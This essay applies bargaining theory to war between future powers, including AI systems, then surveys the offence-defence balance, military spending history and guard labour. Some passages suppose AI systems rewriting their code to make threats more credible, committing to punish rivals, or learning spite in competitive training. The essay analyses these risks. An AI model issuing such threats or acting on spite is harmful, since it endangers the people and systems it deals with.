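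Technology may also make promises easier to trust. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a research agenda on this for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid conflict between advanced AI systems. The agenda uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An arms race has this form if each side wants to arm whatever the other does. Suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one.

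That solves the problem only if the code each side shows controls its weapons. In Clifton's example, two robots choose by pressing a button, and each can read the other's program but can't be sure the other will follow it. Rivals might get around this by jointly building a successor AI whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Copies of it could be stationed in both powers' territory, so enforcement wouldn't have to wait for a signal from home, light years away. Each side would still need to trust that the other hadn't built a secret fleet somewhere else. Early AI systems may also learn how to start a war well before they learn how to build a successor that both sides trust.

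How far the balance of power can shift in space probably depends on the stage of settlement. Within the solar system, an early lead could grow as fast as it does in Jordan Stone's model, and such rapid shifts make preventive war tempting. Mature powers with similar technology in different galaxies would have fewer sudden breakthroughs to fear. But each would see the other's progress only after the light arrived, so even a gradual rise could come as a surprise.

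A first-strike advantage creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because a dead man can't retaliate. If A wins with probability f when it attacks and s when B attacks first, A needs at least f − a to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 1 − s − b. A stable peace is possible only if

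f − s < a + b.

With war costs of 5% and 10%, as before, and rivals of equal strength, A can accept a share of 45% or more, and B can accept any division that gives A up to 60%. If whichever side attacks first has a 55% chance of winning, the range shrinks to between 50% and 55%, and at 60% no division is stable. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often starts wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. The advantage is more likely to do harm by narrowing the range, which makes it easier for bluffing and other problems to cause a war.

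Territory can have a similar effect if holding it gives a military advantage. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and a destructive war followed. According to Fearon, this mechanism requires a small transfer of land to cause a large jump in military strength. Gaining one galaxy among billions is unlikely to do that, but gaining the orbits closest to the Sun might, because a power that controlled them could shade everyone else's collectors.

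If war does break out, the two sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein treats this as a coordination game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Humans have relied on obvious lines, such as shorelines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, to predict whether the other side will hold back. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that an enemy could spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving them territory of their own, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. Widely separated stars would at least provide obvious boundaries.

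### Stakes that don't divide

War can also happen when the disputed issue can't be divided, so that no available settlement falls inside the bargaining range. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which they couldn't split. Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but weak in practice, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also draw lots, as Sicilian mafia families have apparently done to avoid wars over construction contracts.

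Clifton describes a high-tech version of the lottery, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell. If two countries trust the same war simulator, they can run it once and give the whole prize to the winner. Each has the same chance of winning as in a real war, and both avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser then has a reason to fight anyway, so the lottery works only if both sides can commit to honouring the result.

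Energy and matter are about as divisible as anything could be, which should make it easier for powers in space to reach a settlement. Two powers could divide a galaxy star by star, or even share the output of a single star. A few issues would be harder to compromise on, such as who controls Earth, or whether anyone may create minds in order to make them suffer. Division could also be a problem if resources are worth more in one piece. Dai gives the example of black holes, whose capacity to absorb waste entropy grows with the square of their mass, so two halves of a large one could be worth much less than the whole. If the value a power gets from resources grows with the square of its share, it needs a guaranteed 71% to match a coin toss for everything. Two such powers couldn't both be satisfied with a division unless war wasted a large share of the resources, but a lottery for everything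 would satisfy them both.

### Leaders who don't pay, and spite

Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he considers them very important. The same model can include these wars. In the dispute over 100 galaxies, suppose that each ruler feels only a tenth of their side's losses from war. The range of settlements that both rulers prefer to war shrinks from 55–70 galaxies to 59.5–61. If A's ruler also expects glory worth two galaxies, no such settlement remains, and the powers may fight a war that both populations would have made concessions to avoid.

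An AI system that governs itself would have no such gap between ruler and ruled. Human rulers with robot armies might care even less about losses than rulers do now. Goldstein adds that leaders could start a war against AI systems to distract voters from lost jobs. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falklands in 1982 to distract the public from problems at home. Distance could also make rulers more careless, since a government might order a war in another galaxy and never suffer the damage.

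Spite narrows the range because harm to a rival partly makes up for one's own losses. Let each side subtract from its own holdings a fraction s of whatever the other holds. Working through the same inequalities gives a range of width

(a + b) × (1 − s) / (1 + s).

In the same dispute, with s at a half, the bargaining range narrows from 15 galaxies to 5. With s at 1, the powers care as much about hurting each other as about helping themselves, and nothing is left to bargain over. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely but worries about milder forms. An AI system trained to score higher than its opponents can succeed by making them do worse, so training may reward some spite. Developers could look for training environments that do this and change them. Spite should also be a disadvantage in a universe with many powers, because a power that weakens itself to hurt one rival falls behind all the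 others.

Clifton also describes an unforgiving agent that would rather punish a rival forever than accept anything short of its preferred settlement. If two of these meet and want different settlements, they will fight even though neither enjoys the other's losses.

### Racing to commit

A power that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that powers which care only about consequences likewise have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully or learned much about their rivals.

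In Clifton's version of the game, a driver loses 1 by swerving alone, gains 1 if only the other swerves, and loses 10 in a crash. If the drivers can't coordinate, in one equilibrium each drives straight 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. Even a 1% chance of a crash could matter, because a commitment built into an AI system could last as long as the system does.

In a post, Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems, A and B, that each resolve to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. A judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they dispute a region, and A can use all of it but B can use only half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds, since A could hope for twice as much as B, while the Nash solution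 gives each side half. Their demands add up to 117% of the region, so their commitments force them to fight.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems could see this coming and still fall into it, because each gains individually by committing before it knows enough, even though all would gain by waiting. Humans seldom carry out devastating threats, but AI systems could make such threats far more credible by changing their own code. An online post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence could avoid the problem by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw and now defends only the narrower idea that the method might stop a small overlap in demands from ending in disaster. Kokotajlo is uncertain too, and doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the most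 likely outcome.

Better inspection doesn't solve the problem, according to Clifton, because a power sometimes has to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Two civilizations that have yet to detect each other are always in that position, and light delay would keep them in it longer. Clifton's agenda suggests more careful commitments. A power could threaten to attack only if its rival refuses a reasonable split, rather than threatening to attack unless it gets everything. It could also commit to another round of bargaining if the two sides' commitments clash. These fallbacks work only if both sides adopt compatible ones.

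Another proposal is meant to make failure less terrible. A power could adopt a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it treats as if it mattered, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds. If this goal is slightly easier to threaten than the power's real values, a blackmailer will threaten it instead, and carrying out the threat hurts nobody. This could prevent the suffering that makes some threats so much worse than ordinary waste, though the resources used to carry out the threat would still be lost.

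### The advantage of accepting ruin

A threat can also change who gets the resources without anyone carrying it out. In the discussion of strategy-stealing, Dai gave a toy game in which at most one of two players can win. They value the results as follows:

| Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button. If A presses it, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with a 60% chance that B wins if it presses the button. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

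B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A, which values B's victory at 2. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody presses the button, so nothing is destroyed, but B gets everything it wants. A can't copy B's threat, because A cares whether the world survives in B's hands. The game supports Dai's conclusion that a credible threat of ruin gives an advantage over cautious opponents.

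Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher on the other side of that discussion, thought a ruinous scramble for space was possible but pretty unlikely. He expected negotiation to be particularly easy because few of the powers involved would have what he called locust-like values, roughly a drive to grab as much as possible regardless of the waste. Dai answered that negotiation is easy in the toy game too, and A still loses. The two claims are compatible because Greenblatt's is mostly about how much the powers would waste, while Dai's is about who ends up with the resources.

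Greenblatt's guess about values does affect Dai's conclusion, however, because B's threat depends on B placing little value on A's victory. If B valued A's victory at more than 0.6, a fifth of the value of its own, it would rather pass than press. A would then pass too, and each would have an even chance. The advantage Dai describes therefore belongs only to powers that see a rival's success as little better than ruin, and nobody knows how common such powers would be.

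## The balance of offence and defence and the price of armed peace

Two powers can avoid all these failures and still devote a large share of their resources to keeping the peace. A settlement lasts only while neither side would gain by attacking, and if nobody else enforces it, each side has to stay well enough armed to make sure of that. The result is an *armed peace*, a lasting absence of fighting that depends on both sides' arms. The resources it requires depend largely on how much easier it is to hold something than to take it.

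### What the balance measures

Political scientists call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) gives offence the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates the question of how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack from the question of whether a state with a given set of forces does better by striking first or by waiting.

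Twenty years later, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann used only cost, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. The *offence-defence ratio*, or g, follows their definition and is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of defensive spending. A ratio above one favours defence. If it takes $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, g is 3.

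They wanted to treat first-strike advantage as a separate matter, which depends on where weapons are vulnerable. Unprotected missiles on the ground give both sides a reason to fire before they lose them. Bombers that are safe at their bases but easy to shoot down in flight give nobody a reason to attack early. In 1914 the armies of Europe rushed to attack, while the navies, which faced mines, submarines and coastal forts, prepared to defend. A low g can make peace expensive even if nobody gains by shooting first.

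It also matters whether a rival can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade a neighbour. Jervis points out that if the weapons that protect a state are useless for attack, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get some warning when another state starts to buy offensive weapons. But few weapons are purely defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The distinction may be even harder to draw in space, where any ship fast enough to travel between stars could also be used to ram a target.

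### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the *security dilemma*. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British thought it was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often overlooked how their own looked to Germany.

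The cost ratio g determines whether the arms buildup caused by such fears levels off. Suppose one power adds 10 units of arms that can attack as well as defend. If g is 2, its rival can restore its safety with 5 units, the first power responds with 2.5, and the additions keep shrinking, so the total approaches 20 units. If g is 1, every addition calls for an equal one, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money. If g is below 1, each addition is larger than the last.

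States can only act on what they believe about the balance, and they have often misjudged it. Bismarck's quick victories persuaded Europe's leaders that offence had the advantage, so they expected the next war to be short and cheap. Instead, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence in the First World War. Britain and France then concluded that defence had the advantage and felt safe behind their fortifications, while Germany looked for ways around them. Powers with no interstellar wars to learn from could be wrong about g by a factor of thousands, and a cautious one would arm for the worst value it considered plausible.

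Geography can make defence easier. Jervis reasons that if all states were self-sufficient islands, a small army and modest shore defences would keep out almost everyone, and anarchy would matter much less. The distance between stars might have the same effect, depending on what weapons can cross it.

### A simple deterrence sum

Suppose a power holds something worth V and spends d on protecting it. An attacker must spend g × d to take it and gains V if it does. The attack doesn't pay if g × d is more than V, so the holder needs to spend about

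V / g.

That is everything it has if g is 1, 10% if g is 10, and 0.1% if g is 1,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured g for a war in space.

The contest formula leads to the same threshold. If a unit of defence counts g times as much as a unit of attack, and m is 1, an attacker who spends x can expect

V × x / (x + gd).

If the holder has already spent d on defence, a rival's first unit of spending brings in V/(gd), which is less than one unit when d exceeds V/g. A holder with a ninefold advantage can therefore keep everything by visibly spending 11% of V in advance. In the earlier contest, where both sides chose their spending simultaneously, each spent 9% and the holder still lost a tenth of the prize. The holder therefore does better by letting rivals see its defences before they decide whether to arm.

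But complete deterrence isn't always worthwhile. When g is 1, it would use up everything the holder wanted to protect. By the same formula, the holder would do better to spend a quarter of V and accept that an attacker will spend as much and take half. Complete deterrence becomes the holder's best choice only when g reaches 2.

The calculation also assumes that attackers want a profit. A spiteful power that values each unit its rival loses at half a unit of its own would gain 1.5V from a conquest, so deterring it takes 1.5V/g. Some attackers might spend their entire resources, R, out of hatred, principle or fear of being attacked themselves, and stopping one of them takes R/g. If the attacker is a hundred times as rich as the holder, this is impossible at a g of 10 and takes 10% of V at a g of 1,000. An attacker that wants only to destroy may also face a much lower g than one that wants to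 capture its target in working order.

Defences wear out, too. V includes everything the holding will produce over its lifetime, possibly billions of years. Suppose the holder has to replace its defences ten times in that period, each time buying enough to protect whatever value remains. At a g of 10, the ten purchases add up to 55% of V instead of 10%.

Retaliation can make deterrence far cheaper than the sum implies. Jervis argues that no defence could stop a nuclear attack, but that attacking made no sense because the attacker would be destroyed in turn. He estimated in 1978 that the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself, much of it on spare systems. Either superpower could keep its ability to strike back for much less than its rival would have to spend to remove that ability. Deterrence of this kind works only if the rival has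 something to lose and an attack can be traced to its source.

### A model of the costs of anarchy

The deterrence calculation treats the attacker as an outsider with nothing to defend. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends a model by Fearon in which both sides must deter each other indefinitely. It defines the costs of anarchy as the difference between what states end up with and what they would have in permanent peace without arms.

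In the model, two identical states each receive one unit of resources per period. They choose how much to spend on arms, observe each other's choice, and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they split some disputed issues equally and face the same decisions in the next period. If there is a war, the loser gets nothing from then on. The winner takes all the disputed issues, gains something from the loser's territory, and never needs to arm again, but it pays the costs of the war. Peace can last only if each state values it at least as much as the best attack it could make.

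Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the disputed issues be worth 0.2 units per period and the loser's territory 0.5, and let the war cost the winner 0.2 units in every later period. Peace is then worth 1.1 − a to a state that spends a on arms, and victory is worth 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.5. If the states care about the distant future as much as the present, an attacker will gladly put all its resources into arms for one period. It then wins with probability 1/(1 + ga), so peace requires

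1.1 − a ≥ 1.5 / (1 + ga).

The table compares the smallest a that satisfies this with the simpler sum.

| g | Spending under the simple sum, V/g | Arms needed for peace in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | peace is impossible |
| 3 | 33% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The model gives lower figures because conquest gains the attacker only 0.4 units more than an unarmed peace would. Otherwise, the two columns follow the same pattern when defence is strong, and a tenfold increase in the defensive advantage cuts spending by roughly a factor of ten.

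The model differs from the simple sum when defence is weak. Arms make an attack less likely to succeed, but they also make peace less worth keeping. In this example, each state must spend 37% of its resources on arms to keep the peace when g is 2.85, and if g is any lower, no amount of arms can preserve it. Bressler and colleagues prove more generally that peace is the only equilibrium if defence is strong enough, and war is the only one if offence is strong enough. As long as peace lasts, any shift in favour of offence leaves both states worse off, because they need more arms to deter an attack.

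Either peace or war is possible when attackers have the advantage but war causes heavy losses. Both states then prefer peace, but each would rather attack than be caught defending, so war can start because each expects the other to attack.

The model's most surprising result is that welfare follows a U shape as the balance shifts from defence to offence. A strong defence is best, but a strong offence is better than an even balance. When nearly everything depends on who attacks, an extra weapon adds little to a state's chances, so states that care enough about the present spend less on the war. The war is also shorter. It takes an average of 1 + g campaigns, where g is defence's advantage over offence. That is 11 campaigns if defence has a tenfold advantage, 2 if the balance is even, and 1.1 if offence has a tenfold advantage. At an even balance, states spend heavily on arms to keep the peace,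 and any war lasts longer than it would under a strong offence.

None of this holds if the victor loses more than it gains. In the example, once the lasting losses from war exceed 0.6 units per period, even certain victory is worth less than an unarmed peace, and neither state needs any arms. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position. They add that their model leaves out accidental war and harm to bystanders, which are good reasons not to make war more destructive on purpose.

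### Fighting to stop paying

Permanent arming gives rivals a reason to fight that is not among Fearon's three explanations. Suppose two equal powers each spend a share G of their resources on arms for as long as both exist. A war would permanently destroy a share D of their combined resources, but the winner would have no rival left to guard against. Ignoring spending on the war itself, each power keeps 1 − G in peace and an average of 1 − D in war. If arming takes 5% of their resources and a war would destroy 2%, fighting looks better to both.

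Bressler and colleagues list earlier work on this idea, including Robert Powell's 1993 guns-and-butter model, in which states divide their resources between arms and consumption, and Andrew Coe's *Costly Peace* (2011). They note that Immanuel Kant had described it by 1795. In these accounts, a state may choose war even when it fully knows its rival's strength, because the alternative is to keep arming forever.

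The unification of Japan suggests that easier conquest can lead to lasting peace. During more than a century of civil war, armies struggled to take castles and hold land. By the late 1500s, siege cannons and permanent armies had made conquest much easier, and three successive warlords brought the country under one government. Two and a half centuries of peace followed. Before that peace, however, one of the three, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had a huge army and nobody left to fight in Japan, and in 1592 he sent it to invade Korea. That war lasted six years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. A power that defeats one of a hundred rivals still has 99 to guard against, so victory ends the need for arms only if there is nobody else to fear or conquer.

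The argument also depends on how a power feels about risk, because the average of 1 − D includes an even chance of getting nothing. A power with linear values might take that gamble to escape a 5% overhead, but one whose values level off would much rather accept the overhead. Both would do better still by disarming together or merging, if they could trust each other to do it. Armed peace is therefore another commitment problem, because nobody can enforce a promise not to arm.

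Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, find that rivals can spend more on arms when they settle a dispute than when they fight over it. In an earlier model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, war destroys a fixed share of the prize, and settling is always better than fighting in a single round of play. Chang and Luo instead assume that war destroys more when the two sides have more weapons. A power that expects to fight then has a reason to limit its arms, since each extra weapon damages the prize it hopes to win. This restraint is unnecessary when it arms only to guard a settlement, because the weapons will not be used.

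The guns-versus-butter model can show the effect. If two powers have a galaxy each, m is 1, and they plan to settle, each spends half its galaxy on arms and keeps the other half. If they instead plan to fight, and a war fought with Y galaxies' worth of arms destroys a further Y² galaxies, each spends only 0.27 of a galaxy in equilibrium. The war destroys another 0.30 of a galaxy in total, and each power ends up with an average of 0.58. They therefore waste 42% of their resources by fighting, compared with 50% by staying at peace.

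This result depends on Chang and Luo's assumption that the two sides decide whether to fight at the same moment as they decide how much to arm. If they could reconsider after arming, each with only 0.27 of a galaxy in weapons, both would gain by splitting the output and avoiding the destruction. But if they had expected to do that, they would have armed more heavily. The result is probably better evidence of how many resources peace can consume without limits on arms than of how often powers would choose war. Chang and Luo also cite a 2014 experiment by Smith and colleagues in which people fought less often when destruction increased with the number of weapons.

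### When both sides spend more

All these calculations treat g as a constant. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no built-in balance and that their effect depends largely on strategy and politics. Even a defensive weapon such as an anti-missile system can be destabilising. The balance can also change with the sheer amount that both sides spend, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

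One of their models describes an invasion across a front with ten possible points of attack. Each point has room for one unit of troops, and attackers need to outnumber defenders by two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a single point defended by a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through.

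Software works in a similar way. If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the attacker will on average know of 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, that rises to 2.5. If both find all ten, it drops to zero.

In both cases, higher spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern. A fully defended point must hold against attack, the defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough, lower spending must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit, and the attack as a whole must fail unless it succeeds at one or more points. Under these conditions, a rich defender could be far safer than V/g suggests.

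They expect missile defence to be an exception, because interceptors miss, and if a defender fills the sky with them they get in each other's way. In the model they use, every interceptor has the same chance of stopping its target. If that chance is 90% and the defender wants no more than one missile to get through on average, it needs one interceptor per missile against ten missiles, two per missile against a hundred, and three against a thousand. If missiles and interceptors cost the same, g falls from 1 to a half to a third as the attack grows. The decline is slow, though, and even against a trillion missiles the defender would need only twelve interceptors per missile.

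## Military budgets and guard labour in history

Nobody has measured the offence-defence ratio for a war in space, but states on Earth have lived in armed peace for centuries. Their spending on it is the only direct evidence about a permanent defensive overhead. This evidence is good for soldiers and weapons in recent decades, but much poorer for secretive states, earlier centuries and the work of keeping order inside a country.

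### What states spend now

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person, and at 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009. Spending grew for eleven years in a row, and by 41% in real terms over the last decade. The share of output rose much less, from 2.2% in 2016, because economies grew too. China, for example, increased its military spending by 62% over the decade, but this spending was 1.7% of its output at both the start and the end.

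Individual countries range from under 1% to 40%:

| Military spending as a share of output | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% |

Only five of the 40 biggest military spenders spent more than 5% of output on their armed forces in 2025, and three of them (Russia, Ukraine and Israel) were at war. Ukraine spent 40%, which excludes military aid from other governments because SIPRI counts that aid as the donor's spending.

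SIPRI's chart of world military spending begins in 1988 and has a gap in 1991 because it lacks Soviet data for that year, but American records go back further. The United States spent about 14% of its output on defence in 1953, at the end of the Korean War, and about 9% in 1968, during the Vietnam War. The share has since fallen to 3.1%, although the armed forces now cost more in real terms than they did in 1953.

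### Shares of the budget and shares of output

Early modern states look far more warlike when their military spending is measured as a share of the budget rather than of national output. For much of the eighteenth century, the British government took roughly a tenth of national income in taxes and spent about three quarters of its budget on the armed forces or on debts from earlier wars. That comes to about 7.5% of output, the same share as Russia's today, though loans pushed it higher in wartime. The state did little besides fight, but it was small, and most of the country's output was never taxed or borrowed by the government.

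Adding interest on war debt to the original military spending would count the same war twice. The war used up the ships and gunpowder years earlier, and the interest payments transfer money from taxpayers to lenders.

Modern governments also pay for schools, hospitals and pensions, so the armed forces get a smaller share of a much larger budget. In 2025 they received an average of 6.9% of government spending worldwide and 20% in Russia, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for that country.

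The share of output is the right measure of defensive overhead because it covers everything a society could have used for something else. It can still mislead when the society is poor. If people needed four fifths of their output to stay alive, a military burden of 7.5% took more than a third of what they could spare. A mature spacefaring power, with machines to do the work and few people to feed, could spare nearly all its output. We may therefore learn little from the low shares of poor agricultural states about how much such a power would choose to spend.

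Some military effort never appears in a budget. In *Guard Labor*, the economists Bowles and Jayadev (2004) mention Venice in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where the government decided each year whether ships would trade or form a war fleet. A trading ship that the navy can call up costs little extra in peacetime, and much of the loss in wartime is forgone trade.

### Total war

The main powers of the Second World War devoted a far larger share of output to the military than any country does in peacetime:

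| Military share of output | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1% | 15% | 23% | 8% |
| 1940 | 2% | 44% | 40% | 12% |
| 1941 | 11% | 53% | 52% | 23% |
| 1942 | 31% | 52% | 64% | 22% |
| 1943 | 42% | 55% | 70% | 21% |
| 1944 | 42% | 53% | – | – |

These shares leave out the cities the war destroyed and the people it killed. They also lasted only a few years. If a power spends 2.5% of its output on arms in ordinary times and 50% during one five-year war each century, its average over the century is 4.9%, roughly double its peacetime share.

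How long a power could spend a wartime share of its output on arms depends on what else it needs. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, discusses a model in which an economy must replace its worn-out machinery and keep its population loyal, and can spend only the rest on arms. Harrison finds these limits flexible in practice. Between 1941 and 1944, Germany tripled its war production under heavy bombing and added more industrial plant than the bombs destroyed. A power made up entirely of machines would have no civilian living standards to protect, and might sustain a share that human populations have tolerated only briefly.

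### How much the Soviet Union spent

The late Soviet Union is the best-known case of a heavy military burden that lasted for decades without a major war, but nobody is sure how heavy it was. Harrison collects estimates for 1980 that differ by a factor of six:

| Estimate of Soviet military spending in 1980 | Share of government budget | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Budget published at the time | 5.8% | 2.8% |
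| Revised Soviet accounts of 1989 | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 31.9% | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 36.3% | 17.3% |

Harrison calls the published figure a transparent lie. Soviet officials moved weapons purchases and military research into the budget for the civilian economy, apparently to influence arms control talks, which left little under defence except the running costs of the armed forces. The revised accounts corrected much of this. Two former Soviet officials later listed further costs, such as stocks kept for industrial mobilisation, that would have raised the share for 1989 from 8.6% to 10%. Most countries also leave such items out of their defence accounts.

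The CIA estimated Soviet military spending without relying on the official budget. It worked out roughly how many weapons, soldiers and other resources the armed forces used, multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results. The total therefore depends on the prices used. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts the defence burden at about 8% of output in rouble prices and 11% in dollar prices. Conscription causes a similar problem. Harrison notes that conscripts served for much less than civilian workers earned because they feared the penalties for desertion, so their pay understates what the economy lost by having them in uniform.

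American officials also disagreed with each other. In a paper, the US Department of Defense (1975) judged that Soviet military spending was more likely to be 10 to 20% of output than the 6 to 8% estimated in earlier CIA studies. When a secret Soviet figure for 1970 turned out to be more than twice the CIA's, the agency revised its estimate upwards, but said it would have done so anyway. In 1989 the Soviet defence minister was still claiming 3%. Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 9% that May, while US intelligence maintained that the figure was at least 15%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. Harrison also presents a document dated 1981 with higher figures than any of these, but cannot be certain it is genuine.

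Estimates of the Soviet military's share of economic output probably can't be narrowed further than 8 to 17%. Even 8% is several times what most states spend now, and a declassified CIA assessment from the 1980s found that the Soviet share had stayed roughly constant since 1965. The same assessment valued Soviet military programmes in 1983 at $235 billion and American ones at $204 billion. Because the Soviet economy was so much smaller, its military effort took about 14% of output, compared with about 7% for the United States. When a power insists on matching a richer rival, its military burden depends largely on the rival's wealth.

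Harrison doubts that the evidence is strong enough to conclude that military spending ruined the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had already scaled down military plans when the economy began to collapse in 1990. Studies of market economies find no consistent link between military spending and growth, and Harrison offers a possible explanation. If a country pays for arms by cutting consumption, people live permanently worse than they would have, but their living standards keep rising at the same rate. If it cuts investment instead, growth slows only until the stock of machinery has adjusted. On this account, a steady overhead of 5% remains a loss of about 5% rather than compounding into a far larger one.

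### Guarding at home

Military budgets leave out most of the work that people do to protect themselves from their neighbours. In 1848, John Stuart Mill lamented that people used so much of the world's effort and talent to neutralise one another. Bowles and Jayadev tried to count the people who do *guard labour*, their term for work that enforces claims and keeps order instead of producing goods.

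Their count includes soldiers, civilian defence staff, arms workers, police, private guards, and court and prison employees. It also includes supervisors in ordinary workplaces, prisoners and the unemployed. In the model behind the count, employers can't write effort into a contract, so they pay workers more than they could get elsewhere, hire supervisors to watch them and sack those who slack. The threat of dismissal works only if losing a job leaves workers worse off, which unemployment ensures. Prisoners are included for a similar reason, because prison is the penalty that backs up the law.

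Supervisors are harder to count than soldiers. Bowles and Jayadev used an American dictionary of occupations that describes over a thousand jobs, and picked out those that deal mainly with people and involve supervising them. These jobs employed 11.7% of the labour force in 1979. In a 1980 survey, 19.7% of the labour force said they directed the work of more than one subordinate, but only 10.6% both directed subordinates and could reward or punish them. The 11.7% estimate is therefore near the low end of the defensible range.

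By this count, guard labour in the United States grew from 6.0% of the labour force in 1890 to 18.9% in 1948 and 26.1% in 2002. More than half of the increase came between 1929 and 1948, but the method of counting supervisors also changed between those years. Bowles and Jayadev found that the two methods gave similar results in later years, but the size of the jump remains uncertain. The military share peaked at 5.4% in 1966 and fell to 1.5% by 2002, while the shares of guards and prisoners grew.

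Among advanced economies in 2002, guard labour ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. These figures omit police and private guards because data were lacking. Supervisors accounted for most of the difference between Sweden and the United States. They made up 4.4% of the labour force in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States.

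Countries with more unequal incomes also had more guard labour. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the plot behind it includes only eight countries. Bowles and Jayadev say that adding the other countries doesn't fundamentally change the result, and they don't present it as proof of causation. They suspect that people resist inequalities they consider illegitimate, so maintaining those inequalities takes more resources. Jayadev, in *Estimating Guard Labor*, likewise finds less guard labour in countries whose politics people regard as more legitimate.

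The count may also miss a lot of guarding in places that seem to have little. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that the Swiss may rely more on neighbours to keep one another in line, while Americans are more likely to call the police about a noisy party next door.

### Who belongs in the count

Supervisors are the largest group counted as guard labour and the hardest to justify including. A post on Econlib (2007) argues that they may add value by making production more efficient, since if bosses only took workers' output, firms with fewer bosses would make more money and workers would do better on their own. Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that foremen also solve technical problems. They argue that the purpose of guard labour is to enforce claims, not that it is unnecessary.

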